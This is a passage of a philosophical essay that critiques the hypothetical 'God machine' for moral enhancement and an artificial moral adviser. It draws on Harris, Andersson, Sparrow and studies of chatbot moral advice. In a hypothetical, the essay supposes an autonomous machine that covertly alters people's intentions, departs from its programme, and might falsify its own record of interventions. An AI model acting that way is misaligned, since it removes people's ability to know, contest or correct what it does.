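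Research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, suggests what a machine can learn from human writing. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports patterns of judgement that are sensitive to context and go beyond a utilitarian bias, which gives some support to the view that a learning system can do without a fixed formula. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above that of the New York Times's ethics columnist, though this measures what readers find convincing. In the same year Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. One of two contradictory answers must be wrong, whichever moral theory is correct. These models are now old, and later ones may be more consistent.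 But a consistent machine can still be wrong, as the Kentucky machine would have been when it stopped every rescuer.

### The assembly and the lists

Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine, as citizens of a liberal democracy can review their institutions. Persson and Savulescu admitted that their original article had not covered this, and in 2016 they gave the elected assembly as their answer.

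If people began to commit a permitted borderline act more often, the assembly would have a stronger case for preventing it. But the assembly could not change the black list, or a white list of acts that the machine must always permit. If its members were deciding to move an entry from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision, as it would with a murderer's.

Persson and Savulescu concede that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy is fallible, and say that Germans democratically elected Hitler in 1933. Hitler was in fact appointed chancellor, and his party never won a majority in a free election. But voters had made it the largest party, and parliament then voted to give him its powers, so democracies can make dangerous mistakes. An assembly of fanatics that controlled the God machine could remove the torture of a minority from the black list, or use the machine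 against anyone who resisted.

Germany's current constitution has the same kind of protection. Article 79 forbids amendments that would affect certain basic principles, including the duty to respect human dignity. If parliament passed such an amendment, the Constitutional Court would strike it down in public and give its reasons, and the legislators would still remember why they had wanted it. The machine would instead change their minds. A member who had found a good argument against an entry on the list might lose interest in the argument just before the vote. Later members could not tell whether the entry had survived because nobody objected to it or because the machine had removed the objections.

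Locking a list is sensible only if its entries are right, and even the ban on killing innocent and non-consenting people causes problems. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. Doctors expected both to die within months without the operation, but they knew it would kill Mary. The court allowed it, and Jodie survived. Mary was innocent and could not consent, so a machine that applied the ban literally would have stopped the surgeons, and both girls would have died. Harris mentions in a note to *The Immoral Machine* that the judges accepted necessity as a defence but said their judgment applied to this case alone. The case is a strong example for Dancy because the judges trusted their verdict more than any rule they could draw from it.

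The designers could add an exception for such operations, but they would have to think of every exception before they locked the list. Locking the list would also preserve any mistakes in how its authors understood its words. Kentucky's slave-owners could have accepted a ban on killing innocent people while taking a narrow view of who counted, and Williams's questions about fetuses and pigs are partly about who or what deserves that protection.

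A mistake on the white list would do less damage than one on the black list, which would make the right act impossible for everyone. If the machine permanently permitted something terrible, people could still argue against it, refuse to take part, and presumably outlaw it.

The assembly can revise the borderline class, but its revisions might mostly add bans. It can observe how often people commit a permitted act and what harm results, but it cannot observe what would happen if it permitted an act that the machine now prevents, because nobody commits it. Unless the assembly lifted some bans experimentally, it would accumulate evidence for adding bans but not for removing them.

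### A machine that thinks for itself

The lists restrain the assembly, but Harris was at least as worried that a machine able to think for itself would not keep to its programme. He gives the example of a machine that deprives all future children of sight and sexual pleasure, and compares this to the cutting of girls' genitals, which people have practised for centuries, often in the name of a god.

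He adds that children altered before they developed sight or desire would not know what they were missing. He argues that if people lose no freedom when an unnoticed mechanism removes an option they never try to use, then these children would lose none either. This is a little unfair, because Persson and Savulescu could object to blinding children because it harms them, without appealing to freedom. But it is a good warning against relying on complaints to discover the machine's faults, since the people it had harmed most would not know they had been harmed.

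The designers might prevent this case by allowing the machine only to block acts of the listed types, so that it had no means of engineering anybody. But a machine that cannot act on its own moral conclusions cannot correct its designers' mistakes. Designers who want the machine to detect what the slave-owners missed have to let it depart from their own views, and they have no independent way to ensure that it does so in the right direction.

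Harris's comparison with censorship understates the problem, because a banned author knows what he wrote and can complain. Nobody could complain about the machine's intervention, because even the farmer's wife would not know that it had changed her mind. Harris also imagines the machine taking a dislike to Italian and erasing his ability to speak it while he slept. He would discover that loss the next time he tried to speak Italian, but a person who has lost an intention has no similar way to find out.

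A public record of every intervention would be more useful for finding faults in the machine's moral standard than for finding false alarms. It would show that the machine treated hiding fugitives as theft, though it could not prove that the farmer's wife would really have hidden the man. Readers who thought the rule monstrous could object, but they could not change it if the machine's lists were irrevocable. They would also have to trust that a machine that thought for itself had not falsified the record.

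### Designers with the faults they want to cure

Somebody has to write the rules before any assembly can review them. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, Andersson raises this problem against Persson and Savulescu's programme of moral enhancement. If human beings are morally deficient, as Persson and Savulescu claim, the people who design the programme will build their own deficiencies into it. If enhancement comes before the design, some institution must still supervise the enhancement, and its members will be just as deficient. Persson and Savulescu could give up their claim, but then nobody would need enhancing.

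Owen Schaefer replied in the comments that moral education would be objectionable by the same argument, since parents and teachers have faults too. In his view, people usually make good moral decisions but occasionally fail catastrophically, so they can use their judgement to design something that prevents those failures. Andersson answered that anyone can ignore a lecture, and that moral discussion develops gradually, whereas enhancement seems to arrive as a "final" product.

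Schaefer's reply works well for a machine that stops murder. A man who kills in a rage usually knows that killing is wrong, and when calm he could help write the rule that would stop him. But Andersson pointed out that a racist probably acts in accordance with his moral judgements. A designer who shared those judgements would write them into the machine's rules, believing them correct. Sparrow similarly complained in 2013 that calling a drug a "moral enhancement" presupposes a contested account of what acting morally is.

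The flawed-designer objection therefore gets stronger as the machine's list of blocked acts grows. It is weak against a machine that blocks only what most wrongdoers would themselves condemn. But a machine meant to prevent every moral mistake would also have to settle the questions its designers are most likely to get wrong without knowing it.

### An adviser that people can overrule

Savulescu has also defended a much more modest device. He and Giubilini describe software that advises people on how to live up to their own values. Someone who cares about animals but has no time to investigate farms could ask it which eggs to buy. It would gather the facts, apply her stated values, and perhaps rank several options.

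Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial moral adviser on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who judges for everyone, the adviser starts from its user's principles. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* treats this proposal as part of a significant shift in the field from machines that make moral decisions autonomously to machines that support human deliberation.

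An adviser that takes its values from the user would help a psychopath as readily as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that experts build in "moral filters" so that it would never advise killing or stealing, for example. They admit that it is occasionally right to kill to defend someone or steal to save someone from starvation, and that the adviser would be unreliable in such cases. They think this is acceptable because the cases are rare and users who know about the limitation could decide for themselves.

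Kentucky's experts would have counted hiding a fugitive as stealing, so their adviser would not have recommended it. But the farmer's wife could have read its advice, found it wicked and hidden the man anyway. She could also have told her neighbours about the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to sometimes lead people to revise their principles, and sometimes to reject the advice.

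In practice, people may stop questioning the machine. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will die and his organs will save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its recommendation and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, though nobody would think that of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments. He believes that a moral decision belongs to the person who has to make it, and that the value of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Herzog expects economic pressure to discourage questioning further, because users save time only if they accept the answers without scrutiny. Moral thought would then be limited to what the software could handle. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial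 moral advisors* describes a proposed remedy, in which the adviser asks questions and challenges its users' assumptions instead of delivering verdicts.

No form of the adviser can guarantee that its user will act morally. It mainly helps people who want to do right but lack information, whereas the God machine is meant to stop people who intend to do wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest linking the adviser to sensors that would warn users when their physical state made them likely to be aggressive. Neil might go home if he got such a warning outside his uncle's house, but he could also switch the adviser off, and someone planning to release an engineered virus would never consult it.

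If people can overrule a machine's mistakes, they can also reject its correct advice. The designers could let it block only mistaken refusals, but it would have to identify them by the same standard that produced its advice. In Kentucky, it would have blocked the farmer's wife's refusal.
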